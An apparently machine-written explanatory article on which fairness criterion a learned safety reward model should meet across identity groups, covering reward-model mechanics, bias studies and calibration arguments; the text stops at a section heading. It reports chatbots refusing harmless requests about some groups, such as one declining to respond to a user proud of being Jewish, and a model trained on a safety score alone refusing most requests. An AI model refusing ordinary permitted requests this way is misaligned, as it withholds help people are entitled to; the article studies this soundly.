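# Which fairness criterion a learned safety reward model should satisfy across identity groups

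## What a safety reward model is and how it trains a language model

A safety reward model is a learned model that scores how harmful a piece of text is. Developers use its scores to train another model, usually the language model behind a chatbot, to write less of what the reward model penalises. The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a sample of a model's answers. A reward model trained on those judgments then scores answers in their place, because training produces far more answers than people could grade by hand.

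Scorers of this kind have often given high harm scores to harmless text just because it names a group, such as gay people or Muslims, or is written in a minority dialect. Researchers have proposed several standards for a fair score, but in general no scorer can meet them all at once. Which standard makes sense depends a good deal on how developers build and use the score.

### From judgements to scores

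Developers usually start with a language model they have already tuned on example answers. People or another model judge a sample of its responses for harm. Developers can turn those judgements into a scorer in two ways, which produce scores with different meanings.

An absolute scorer rates one text at a time. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe one in *DeepSeek-R1*, their report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They gathered responses to 106,000 prompts, labeled each response safe or unsafe under written guidelines, and trained the scorer to predict the label. Its output can easily be read as a harm score, an estimated probability that the text is harmful.

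An existing language model can also supply such a number with no extra training for scoring. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), the model being trained also acts as the judge. It receives separate written instructions for each of ten kinds of harm, and the score comes from the probability it assigns to the word "Safe" versus "Unsafe", not from text it generates. Subtracting a harm score from 1 turns it into a reward. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) does this with the probability of harm, so a response with a harm score of 0.2 earns a reward of 0.8.

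A pairwise scorer learns from comparisons instead. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The usual way to turn their picks into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, which assumes that each response has a hidden reward and that the gap between two rewards fixes how often people prefer one response to the other. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, set out the standard version. The probability that annotators prefer response y₁ to response y₂ under prompt x is

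P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Developers fit the reward r by minimising the loss

L(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ],

where y⁺ is the response that annotators chose, y⁻ is the one they rejected, and E is the average over all the pairs. If the chosen response has reward 2 and the rejected one has reward 1, the model puts the probability of that choice at σ(1), about 0.73. Widening the gap in the right direction lowers the loss.

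The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant c(x) to every reward under prompt x does not change the result. Rewards of 7 and 6 give 0.73, as do rewards of 2 and 1. The data therefore cannot determine the constant, which can be different for each prompt. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) infer from this in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that rewards under different prompts need not share a common scale. If an answer to a question about one religion gets a reward of 6 and an answer to the same question about another religion gets 3, the two numbers alone are not evidence of bias, because the gap may come only from the prompts' different constants.

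A loss on absolute ratings leaves no such freedom. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, show this for squared error. Let eᵢ be the reward minus the human rating for response i, and let ē be the average of these errors over the n responses to one prompt. Then

(1/n) Σ eᵢ² = (1/n) Σ (eᵢ − ē)² + ē².

Adding a constant to all the rewards changes the second term on the right but not the first, so training pushes the constant towards its correct value. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched pairs of small reward models with and without the second term, then had each model pick the best 30 per cent of responses from a pool that spanned 1,123 prompts. At the larger of two sizes, the model without the term ranked slightly more pairs of responses to the same prompt correctly (76.1 per cent, against 75.3), but the responses it picked from the whole pool were 0.118 points less helpful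 on a scale from 0 to 4. The effect is small, but it held for every pair of training runs. A model's accuracy at ranking responses to the same prompt is therefore a poor guide to whether its scores are comparable across prompts.

### From scores to a policy

The model under training is called the policy, because mathematically it is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. During reinforcement learning it generates responses, the scorer rates them, and the training algorithm makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less so. Left to run freely, this can wreck the model, since a scorer is only a stand-in for what people want and some strange text may score well. Developers therefore keep a copy from before reward training, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. Wang and colleagues write the objective as

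maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

Here π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over responses y generated by the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ more. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, so a smaller β lets the reward change the policy more. Guo and colleagues used 0.001 in the first stage of training DeepSeek-R1. Every 400 steps they also replaced the reference model with the latest policy, which lets the policy move further from the original reference model. The objective has an exact solution, which reweights the reference model's probabilities according to reward.

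The free constant c(x) does not affect which policy is best, because adding it to every reward under a prompt changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training algorithm that DeepSeek's researchers introduced and many others now use, samples several responses to one prompt and standardises their rewards against each other, which removes the constant. As Demir and colleagues stress, any gap between responses to the same prompt remains. Suppose a user asks for a short story, and the scorer rates stories with a Muslim character 0.3 higher for harm than otherwise similar stories without one. Standardising preserves the order of those stories, so training will make the language model less likely to include a Muslim character.

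A harm score is also a poor objective by itself, because a model that declines to answer does little harm. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports that when one of its safety classifiers supplied the only reward for a small chat model, the model became nearly perfectly safe, mostly by refusing an extremely large share of requests. A mixed reward that also penalised needless refusals raised the model's safety rating from about 60 to over 97 without making it refuse so often. In practice, then, harm is one term among several, and how much a given harm score lowers a response's total reward depends on how developers combine the terms.

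### How laboratories produce the judgements now

A few years ago, most of the judgements came from people comparing pairs of responses. *Llama 2* (2023), on Meta's open chat models, describes training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals sometimes conflict and a single model may do badly at both. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) also describes a separate safety model, trained on pairs that expert annotators had marked for violations. DeepSeek's researchers trained their helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs but their safety model on responses labelled one at a time.

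Language models now do a growing share of preference labeling. In Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, Anthropic had a language model decide which of two responses was better, trained a preference model on those decisions, and used the preference model as the reward. According to Lee and colleagues, safety training in 2026 increasingly replaces human preference labels with automated judges.

Many of these judges now apply written rules. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the version that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category with its own written specification of what an output may contain. One scorer rates how well the response follows that specification, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance, with borderline cases in between. Another rates helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the reward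 is the product of the two scores. A thorough answer that severely violates the specification therefore gets no reward, while a refusal that offers useful alternatives can still get a fair amount. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes training models with reinforcement learning to follow specific guidelines and policies, and its main measure in testing is still the share of safe completions.

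Google combines a reward model fitted to human preferences with a "Critic", a language model that grades responses against fixed rubrics, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Anthropic relies on a constitution, a long document about the values it wants its model Claude to have. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version and explained that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic also still engages human workers through outside platforms to choose between responses and evaluate safety, according to its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released later that year.

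*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), on safety training for reasoning models, reports that adding explicit scoring guidelines brought an AI grader's scores significantly closer to those of human annotators. But if the annotators misjudge text about some group, a grader that agrees with them more closely will misjudge it too. A scorer that works well in ordinary conversation also may not work elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, filtered training transcripts about ethical dilemmas using scores from Anthropic's preference model, and got worse results than with a language model prompted to look for the specific misbehaviour. They suspect that the preference model was poorly calibrated on good behaviour in such dilemmas.

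### Three meanings of "group"

A claim that a scorer treats groups unequally can refer to different sets of people. Most research on toxicity classifiers concerns the group that a text names, such as whether a comment about gay people gets a higher harm score than the same comment about straight people. Demir and colleagues instead study demographic information in the prompt, as when a patient mentions being a woman before asking a medical question. The concern is that the user gets a worse answer, even if the answer never mentions women. Dialect mostly belongs in this second category, since it indicates who wrote a text rather than whom it discusses.

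People from different groups can disagree about whether a joke or a reclaimed slur is harmful, so the choice of raters can change the labels. A scorer that looks fair against one set of raters' labels may look unfair against another's. If the labels are based on written rules, they depend partly on the judgment of whoever writes the rules.

### A running example and three criteria

Our example uses 2,000 online comments, each naming one of two groups. "Group" means the group named in the text. Of the 1,000 comments that name group A, 300 are harmful, and of the 1,000 that name group B, 100 are. The share of harmful comments, called the base rate, is therefore 30 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B. We assume for now that the labels are right. Each comment's harm score is subtracted from its reward.

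Measuring a scorer's error rates requires choosing a threshold, say 0.5, and flagging every comment that scores above it. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the scorer flags. The false negative rate is the share of harmful comments that it fails to flag.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments (base rate) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Harmless comments flagged (false positive rate) | 140 of 700 (20%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
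| Harmful comments missed (false negative rate) | 30 of 300 (10%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

The scorer misses 30 harmful comments about each group, but its false negative rate is three times as high for B because fewer of the harmful comments are about B. It is also four times as likely to flag a harmless comment that names A as one that names B. These rates apply only at the threshold chosen for the test, and training often uses the score directly, without a threshold.

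Calibration within groups requires that, for each group, the share of comments with a given score that are harmful equals that score. For example, 40 per cent of the A comments scored 0.4 must be harmful, and so must 40 per cent of the B comments scored 0.4. Error-rate parity, also called equalized odds, requires A and B to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Counterfactual invariance requires a comment to keep its score when only the identity in it changes. Wang and colleagues write this as r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for a text T and any two identities z and z′.

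Checking calibration or error rates requires reliable labels for which comments are harmful, whereas checking invariance requires only the comment and its edited copy. A Bradley–Terry reward can be shifted by a different constant for each prompt, so it cannot be calibrated in this sense until someone sets those constants. A fair test of its invariance has to place the original and the edited copy under the same prompt, since otherwise the constants alone could make their scores differ.

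## Evidence that harmless text about some groups is scored as harmful

Some of the earliest evidence comes from toxicity classifiers, which websites use to find abusive comments. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied one that scores comments on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. It was trained on 127,820 comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, where "toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of the discussion. Early versions gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

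The researchers traced this to how often identity words appeared in toxic comments. "Gay" appeared in 3 per cent of toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments. In a held-out sample, 9.6 per cent of comments were toxic. If the training data had about the same share, then by Bayes' rule the chance that a comment containing "gay" is toxic is 0.096 × 0.03 / 0.005, or about 58 per cent. The same calculation gives very different base rates for other words, though these are rough estimates because the published frequencies are rounded.

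| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The classifier was given whole sentences, and "I am a gay man" is not abusive. A score of 0.58 would be sensible if the classifier had been given only the word "gay". Dixon and colleagues think the training data had too few harmless sentences containing the word for the classifier to learn to distinguish them from abusive ones.

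One test for this bias uses templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [identity]", each filled with a wide range of identity terms to produce 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Since every term goes into the same templates, a difference in error rates between two terms has to come from the terms themselves. With real comments, it might come from differences in what people write about each group. The test sentences are short and artificial, so they can show that a bias exists but not how often it would affect real comments.

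They then tried a simple remedy. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, nearly all harmless, that contained the most skewed terms, enough to bring each term's share of toxic examples into line with the overall share. They also matched the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. As a control, they trained another version with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles. For each term they took the gap between its false positive rate and the overall rate, and added up the gaps. The total fell by 29 per cent with the targeted passages and rose by 5 per cent with the random ones. The corresponding total for false negatives fell by 16 per cent, although they had added only harmless text. The classifier remained about as good as before at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones. Some terms still had clearly higher error rates than others, so the remedy reduced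 the bias without removing it. (All these error rates depend on a threshold, which is why the same researchers also proposed a measure that needs none, and *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) developed more.)

Dixon and colleagues also point out that the harm depends on how a website uses the scores. If it removes every comment above a threshold, it will remove some harmless comments about being gay. But if moderators check every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, those same comments may appear sooner than others. Reward training is closer to removing comments, because it makes the policy less likely to write whatever gets a high harm score.

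Reward models can pick up similar associations. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) ranked single words by the reward they received as answers to a prompt about the "greatest thing ever". Words like "freedom" and "LOVE" scored very high. One model ranked slurs and words such as "murderers" near the bottom, which suggests that its training had rewarded harmlessness. But that model and another also gave low rewards to some words for minorities, including "blacks" and "homosexuals". It is unclear how much this shows, because real answers are rarely one word long and many people find these two plural nouns disparaging in themselves. A low score for "homosexuals" may not mean a low score for a sentence about a gay couple.

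### The same answer in two dialects

Toxicity classifiers also tend to score African American English as more toxic than standard English. Ghimire (2025) reports in *How AI Fails* that one widely used classifier gave tweets in the dialect an average score of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for tweets in standard English, though the two sets of tweets differed in content. Human raters, too, are more likely to label tweets in African American English offensive.

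In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for a similar bias, using matched texts. They took the 1,843 examples that did not involve programming from RewardBench, a standard test set in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. They then used software to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American Language (their preferred term), using fixed rules for grammar and pronunciation, so that "What is identity theft?" became "What identity theft?" A reward model gets an example right if it gives the better answer the higher reward.

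All 17 models were less accurate on the rewritten text, by an average of 4 percentage points, with drops ranging from 1 to 7 points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models. Even InternLM2-20B, one of the most accurate, fell from 89 per cent to 85.

This is a drop in ranking accuracy, not a higher harm score. Some of the mistakes look like false positives. For "What identity theft?", one model scored a flat refusal above a correct explanation. When a user asked where to have a sick dog put down, another scored a refusal above a sympathetic answer. Other mistakes went in the opposite direction. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored the reply "1234" above a refusal, and another scored a poem about the inferiority of women above an answer that declined to write it. The accuracy figures combine both kinds of mistake, so they show that the models are less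 reliable on this dialect, but not that they score it as more harmful.

A second test compared the rewards for the same answer in the two dialects. All 17 models scored the mainstream English version higher, with a moderate to large standardised difference (Cohen's d of 0.44 to 1.03). But when Mire and colleagues repeated the test on 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American version higher, and two showed no significant difference.

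The rewriting software produced phrases like "deh owner of deh device", and students who speak the dialect rated the naturalness of text made with the pronunciation rules at only 3 out of 5. The reward models may therefore have been penalizing clumsy text rather than the dialect itself. But the tweets had no prompts, and reward models normally score responses to prompts, so Mire and colleagues put more weight on the rewritten test set. Because the two tests disagree, it seems safer to treat the size of the bias, and for some models even its direction, as unsettled.

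The third test kept the prompt in African American Language and changed only the dialect of the answer. Every model gave the mainstream answer a higher reward, with differences of 0.34 to 0.85. This test is the most relevant to training, because training acts on reward differences between answers to the same prompt. A chatbot trained with these rewards would learn to answer in mainstream English whatever the user's dialect. This is not clearly unfair. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English.

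### A stated identity in front of the same answer

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of translation by leaving the answer unchanged and adding a short sentence before it, such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." Because the sentence is added to the answer, not the prompt, the group is the one the answer's apparent author claims to belong to. Such a sentence would be odd coming from a chatbot, and the researchers present the method as a diagnostic, not as a picture of normal use.

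They trained their own reward models on public data. Most of it came from Reddit advice forums, where upvotes showed which of two replies readers preferred. The rest came from an Anthropic dataset of machine-written answers, with separate examples for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The paper's first measure is a win rate. The reward model compares two copies of an answer that differ only in the opening sentence, and an unbiased model should prefer each version half the time. The "deviation" is the win rate minus 0.5. With a reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on Reddit's legal advice forum, answers opening with "I am a woman." beat the same answers opening with "I am a man." 90 per cent of the time, a deviation of 0.405. They beat the same answers with no added sentence 99 per cent of the time. Answers opening with "I am black." beat those opening with "I am white." 79 per cent of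 the time.

A win rate counts a small margin the same as a large one. The second measure shows whether the preference is strong enough to override the quality of the answer. Kumar and colleagues put one sentence in front of the better of two real answers and a different sentence in front of the worse, then recorded how far the model's accuracy moved from its usual 79 per cent.

| Added to the better answer | Added to the worse answer | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
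|---|---|---|
| nothing | "I am a woman." | −18.0 |
| "I am a man." | "I am a woman." | −9.2 |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | +5.8 |
| nothing | "I am black." | −15.2 |
| "I am white." | "I am black." | −10.2 |
| "I am black." | "I am white." | +7.2 |

So the effect changes many verdicts, though most stay the same. On another Reddit forum, about human resources, adding "I am a man." to the better answer and "I am a woman." to the worse one lowered accuracy to 47 per cent, slightly below chance.

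On all the Reddit data, the reward models scored answers higher when the opening identified the writer as a woman rather than a man. They also usually scored "I am black." above "I am hispanic." and "I am hispanic." above "I am white." On Anthropic's data, answers with no statement of gender scored highest, and "I am white." often scored above "I am black." The researchers suspect that a human-sounding opening looks out of place among machine-written answers. This could explain why answers with no statement of gender scored highest, but not why one race scored above another, since both statements of race are equally out of place.

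On Anthropic's full dataset, the added sentences changed accuracy by about 10 points on average, but the effect was much weaker on the harmlessness examples alone. The evidence of bias was therefore weakest in the data closest to a safety reward model's, and most of the striking results come from models that learned which advice Reddit users like. A developer who wants to know whether a particular safety scorer is biased would have to run the test on that scorer.

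The biases seem to come mostly from the preference data. Before reward training, the underlying language models differed in their preferences. For instance, Flan-T5-Large preferred "white" to "hispanic", while Falcon-7B preferred the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, they all had similar preferences.

If the data causes the bias, changing the data might remove it. Kumar and colleagues added three copies of every training example, with randomly chosen opening sentences on the two answers, and kept the original label for which answer was better. This teaches the model that the opening sentence doesn't affect quality. The retrained Llama 2 model had almost no preference between the stated identities, its accuracy changed much less when the two answers had different opening sentences, and it performed almost as well as before on ordinary examples. However, it came to prefer answers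 with no added sentence. Training on race also reduced the effect of gender on accuracy, and training on gender reduced the effect of race, but less than training on the affected category itself did.

Dixon's team added harmless examples to correct a skewed association. This method adds pairs of examples that differ in identity and trains the model to ignore the difference. It assumes that the identity is irrelevant, which is reasonable for most legal advice but would be wrong for a reply that draws on personal experience of, say, racial discrimination.

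### Average rewards for different groups

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) make the most sweeping claim of unfairness. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, they tested eight leading reward models and found significant "group unfairness" in every one. The groups, however, were academic disciplines, which the researchers treated as occupational groups. They took 2,000 papers from each of eight fields on the preprint server arXiv, including physics, economics and computer science. Each prompt asked for an abstract to go with a paper's title, and the paper's real abstract served as the answer. They reasoned that because experts wrote all the abstracts, a fair reward model should give every field the same average reward. This is a form of demographic parity, which requires average scores to be equal across groups.

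None of the models met the fairness criterion. Depending on the model, between 23 and 26 of the 28 pairs of fields had significantly different averages.

Comparing groups by their average rewards on different prompts is reasonable because people from different groups often ask different questions and seldom state their identity, so swapping identity words in a prompt misses much of what might go wrong. But Bradley–Terry rewards are determined only up to a constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. Each prompt in the study belongs to only one field, so a difference between two fields' average rewards could come entirely from these constants.

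Song and colleagues' measure of the gap has a related flaw. It divides the difference between the highest and lowest group averages by the overall average. If two groups average 1 and 2, and the overall average is 1.5, the measure gives 67 per cent. Adding 10 to every reward changes no preference and no training result, but it lowers the measure to 9 per cent. One of the eight models has a gap of −112 per cent because its average reward is below zero. The finding that the two top-ranked reward models are also the fairest relies on this measure, so it may reflect little more than where each model's scores are centred. By the study's other test, which compares differences between fields with the variation inside each field, the top-ranked model had the second-largest disparity of the eight.

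The differences between fields are not random. The averages of five other models had a correlation above 0.8 with those of the top-ranked model, so something about the fields affects many reward models in the same way. It might be the length or style of their abstracts, or how closely they resemble the training data. Even a real gap would have little effect on training with GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt, but it would matter if a developer picked the highest-scoring answers from a pool that mixed many prompts. The study compares groups such as economists and physicists, so it is not evidence about whether harmless text about Muslims or gay people gets a lower reward.

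### Refusals in finished chat models

The scorers behind commercial chatbots are mostly private, so outside researchers usually test the finished model. They can check whether it refuses harmless requests about some groups more often than others, and whether it complies more readily with harmful requests about some groups. These errors correspond to a scorer's false positives and false negatives, with a refusal counted as a flag. False negatives are easy to overlook in this debate, but a model that causes few false alarms because it seldom refuses requests about a group may also write abuse about that group when asked.

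Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models refuse harmful requests about some groups more often than others. They took 800 templates for harmful requests, such as a news report blaming a group for global conflicts, and filled in each template with 41 different groups. They gave the resulting 32,800 prompts to three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models should refuse every prompt, so a low refusal rate for a group means weaker protection for that group.

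Only the group changed within each template, yet the models treated the groups differently. In one example, a model declined to list stereotypes about Mexicans but listed them for French people. Across the models, requests about Mexicans were refused most often of any nationality, and requests about Americans, Canadians and French people least often. Among religions, the models refused most often for Jews and Muslims and least often for Taoists, with atheists and Christians also near the bottom. They generally refused more often for transgender people than for men or women. The differences between groups were significant for every combination of model and category except GPT-4o and gender.

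When Khorramrouz and Levy combined two identities, the refusal rate was usually between the rates for each identity alone. But adding a transgender identity to a nationality or religion with a low refusal rate often raised the rate sharply. Whether the models refuse seems to depend partly on which groups are named, not only on what the user wants done.

The refusal rates are fairly reliable. The researchers labelled the responses using keywords and then the language models themselves, and two people who checked 500 responses agreed closely with the labels for outright refusals. The labels were much less reliable at distinguishing full compliance from "partial refusal", where a model writes the harmful text but adds a disclaimer.

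The evidence above does not show that the models also refuse harmless requests about the groups they protect most. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both kinds of error in 21 open-weight models. Its main evidence on groups comes from ToxiGen, a set of about 250,000 machine-generated statements, half of them toxic, about 13 groups. Another language model classified each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer.

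Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6 per cent of the harmless prompts overall, but 16.3 per cent of those about Jewish people and 11.5 per cent of those about Latinos. The slightly older Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a writer who said they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a response might seem discriminatory. This is very similar to the error of a decade ago in which "I am a gay man" received a high toxicity score, except that the user now gets a refusal.

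The rate of such refusals varies widely between models. On the same harmless prompts, Llama 3 8B refused 17 per cent of the time, Llama 3.3 70B 2 per cent, and Qwen 2.5 7B about 3 per cent. The figures are fairly robust to the choice of judge model. Llama 3.1 8B's overall refusal rate was 8.7 per cent with a second judge model from another developer, almost the same as with the first.

The results on weaker protection are less reliable. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe responses to 0.19 per cent of toxic prompts about Jewish people and 0.20 per cent of those about women, but to only 0.04 per cent of those about Muslims. If these rates are right, the model was unusually likely both to refuse harmless prompts about Jewish people and to comply with toxic ones. But with roughly 10,000 toxic prompts for each group, the rates amount to only about 19 unsafe responses about Jewish people and 4 about Muslims.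 The two judges also differed on what counts as unsafe. The model's overall rate was 0.11 per cent according to one and 1.12 per cent according to the other, a tenfold difference that is much larger than most of the gaps between groups.

Al Hasan and Biswas's figures give only limited support for their conclusion that models consistently protect people with disabilities less well than prominent racial and religious groups. Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter model from India, gave unsafe responses to 9 per cent of toxic prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group and model. But Airavata was the only model for which mental disability was clearly the worst of the 13 categories, and for DeepSeek-R1-7B it was the best.

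There is firmer evidence that refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones are almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03 across the models. In a test of borderline requests, Airavata refused 41 per cent of the harmless ones and complied with 12 per cent of the harmful ones, while Qwen 2.5 7B stayed below 1 per cent on both measures. Refusing more harmless requests about a group is therefore not simply a necessary part of protecting that group.

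Neither audit shows that a reward model caused the differences. A chatbot's refusals also depend on the text it first learned from, the example answers developers gave it before reward training, and any filters around it. Khorramrouz and Levy did not investigate causes, although they found that turning on Gemini's adjustable safety filters made little difference to its responses. Al Hasan and Biswas suspect that safety datasets concentrate on the most prominent groups, but acknowledge that they cannot confirm this from the models' behaviour. To show that a reward model is responsible, researchers would need to test the same chatbot before and after reward training, or train two copies that differ only in the reward.

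## The case for calibration within each group

To state calibration within groups formally, let S be a text's score, let G be the group it names, and let Y be 1 if the text is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The condition is

P( Y = 1 | S = s, G = g ) = s, for every score s and every group g.

Calibration over all texts together is a much weaker condition than calibration within each group. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, give the example of 100 released prisoners who all have a score of 0.8 for the risk of reoffending. Eighty of them reoffend, so the score is calibrated for the prisoners as a whole. But if 81 of them are men, and 80 of those men reoffend, the score is too low for the men and far too high for the 19 women, none of whom reoffend.

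Some researchers require only that a given score correspond to the same frequency of harm in every group, even if that frequency differs from the score. Loi and Heitz call this between-group calibration. A scorer passes this weaker test if, for example, 20 per cent of the comments it scores at 0.4 are harmful in both group A and group B. A moderator could correct for the difference by reading 0.4 as 0.2. Reward training uses the score without correction, so it needs the stronger condition that the score match the frequency in each group.

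The free constant in a Bradley–Terry reward rules out this kind of calibration, but it cancels in the preference probability p̂ that the model predicts, so developers can ask for calibration there:

P( y₁ preferred to y₂ | p̂ = p, G = g ) = p.

If G marks pairs in which only one response names group A, the order of the responses affects whether the calibration check detects an error. Suppose annotators prefer the response naming A in 60 per cent of the pairs that the model rates as even. If that response comes first in half of these pairs, annotators prefer the first response 50 per cent of the time, which matches the model's rating and hides the error. Putting the response that names A first in every pair gives 60 per cent instead, which reveals the error.

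The word "calibration" also has a different meaning in work on reward training. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines the "calibrated reward" of a response as the probability that it earns a higher reward than a random response from the reference model to the same prompt, with ties counting half. The team sampled 100 reference responses for each prompt, so a response that scores higher than 90 of them gets 0.9. This value is a rank, so it stays the same under any transformation of the rewards that keeps their order. Even if every response to a prompt is harmless, the lowest-ranked one gets a value near 0. *InfAlign* reports that reward models are typically miscalibrated, meaning that their rewards do not match these ranks. This kind of calibration does not address fairness between groups, because if a reward model scores stories with a Muslim character below similar stories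 without one, calibrating the rewards keeps that order.

### One threshold for everyone

The usual argument for calibration is that a score of 0.3 should mean a 30 per cent risk whoever the text is about. Some simple decision theory shows why that is useful. Suppose that blocking a harmless comment costs a and letting a harmful one through costs b. If a comment has probability p of being harmful, blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)a and publishing it has an expected cost of pb. A moderator who wants to keep costs down should block it whenever

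p > a / (a + b).

If a missed harmful comment is four times as bad as a wrongly blocked harmless one, the threshold is 0.2. The group does not appear in the formula, so one threshold is best for every group as long as the costs are the same. A moderator who has calibrated scores can apply it to them directly. If only 10 per cent of the A comments with a score of 0.3 are harmful, the moderator will block comments that should have stayed up by the moderator's own standards. And if mistakes about one group do more damage than mistakes about another, the thresholds should differ, but the moderator still needs true probabilities to apply them. (All this assumes that the labels are right, since a scorer calibrated to biased labels reproduces the bias.)

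Loi and Heitz use the same reasoning to show how miscalibration can hurt people. Ann and Bob choose films using a predicted probability p that they will enjoy each one. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. Watching is worth 2p − 1 on average, so they should watch whenever p is above 0.5. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this rule gains them an average of 0.25 per recommendation. Ann's scores are calibrated, but suppose Bob's are 0.2 too high around the threshold. He then watches every film with a true p above 0.3, and his average gain falls to 0.21. Loi and Heitz argue that if the system does this to men in general, it discriminates against them.

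Equal error rates alone would not protect Bob. Men could receive as many bad recommendations as women, but the men's could mostly be for films with a p of about 0.1 and the women's for films with a p of about 0.4. A man would then lose 0.8 on average from each mistake, and a woman 0.2.

### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, considers eleven statistical criteria and argues that none of them, except perhaps calibration within groups, is necessary for fairness. One plainly fair predictor that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness does not require it.

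In Hedden's example, each person gets a random coin and then a random place in one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true probability of landing heads, and the task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method uses the label as the score and predicts heads when it is above 0.5. This method ignores the rooms, and no other method can be expected to do as well.

Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict. In room A that makes 9 + 1 = 10 heads, and in room B 6 + 4 = 10, so the base rates are equal. The scores are calibrated in both rooms, but the predictor violates all ten of the other criteria, each of which requires one of these figures to be the same in both rooms:

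| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people whose coin lands heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coin lands tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Share of "heads" predictions that are right | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Share of "tails" predictions that are right | 7/8 | 3/5 |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
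| Overall error rate | 4/20 | 8/20 |
| Share of people with a "heads" prediction | 12/20 | 10/20 |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 12/10 | 10/10 |

The predictor does worse in room B because the coins there are closer to 0.5, which makes them harder to predict. Something similar could happen with comments. If most comments about one group are plainly abusive or plainly harmless, and most about another are jokes that could be read as either, even an ideal scorer will make more mistakes on comments about the second group.

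The coin example rules out the competing criteria, but it is not an argument for calibration itself. Hedden argues for calibration from the idea that a score should have the same evidential value for everyone, and grants that fairness may require only the between-group version of calibration. Hedden also thinks that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, and that violating the other criteria can still be evidence that something is wrong.

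It is less clear how far the coin example applies to other predictions. *People are not coins* (2022) replies to Hedden that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Hedden accepts that the case is unrealistic, since race, unlike a room, affects people's features and behaviour, but points out that the argument needs only one counterexample. This seems logically right. However, the coin predictor is so clearly fair because the label gives the true probability and has no connection with the room. A harm scorer has no such label and must estimate the risk from the words of the comment, which include the name of the group.

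### A calibrated score can depend on identity alone

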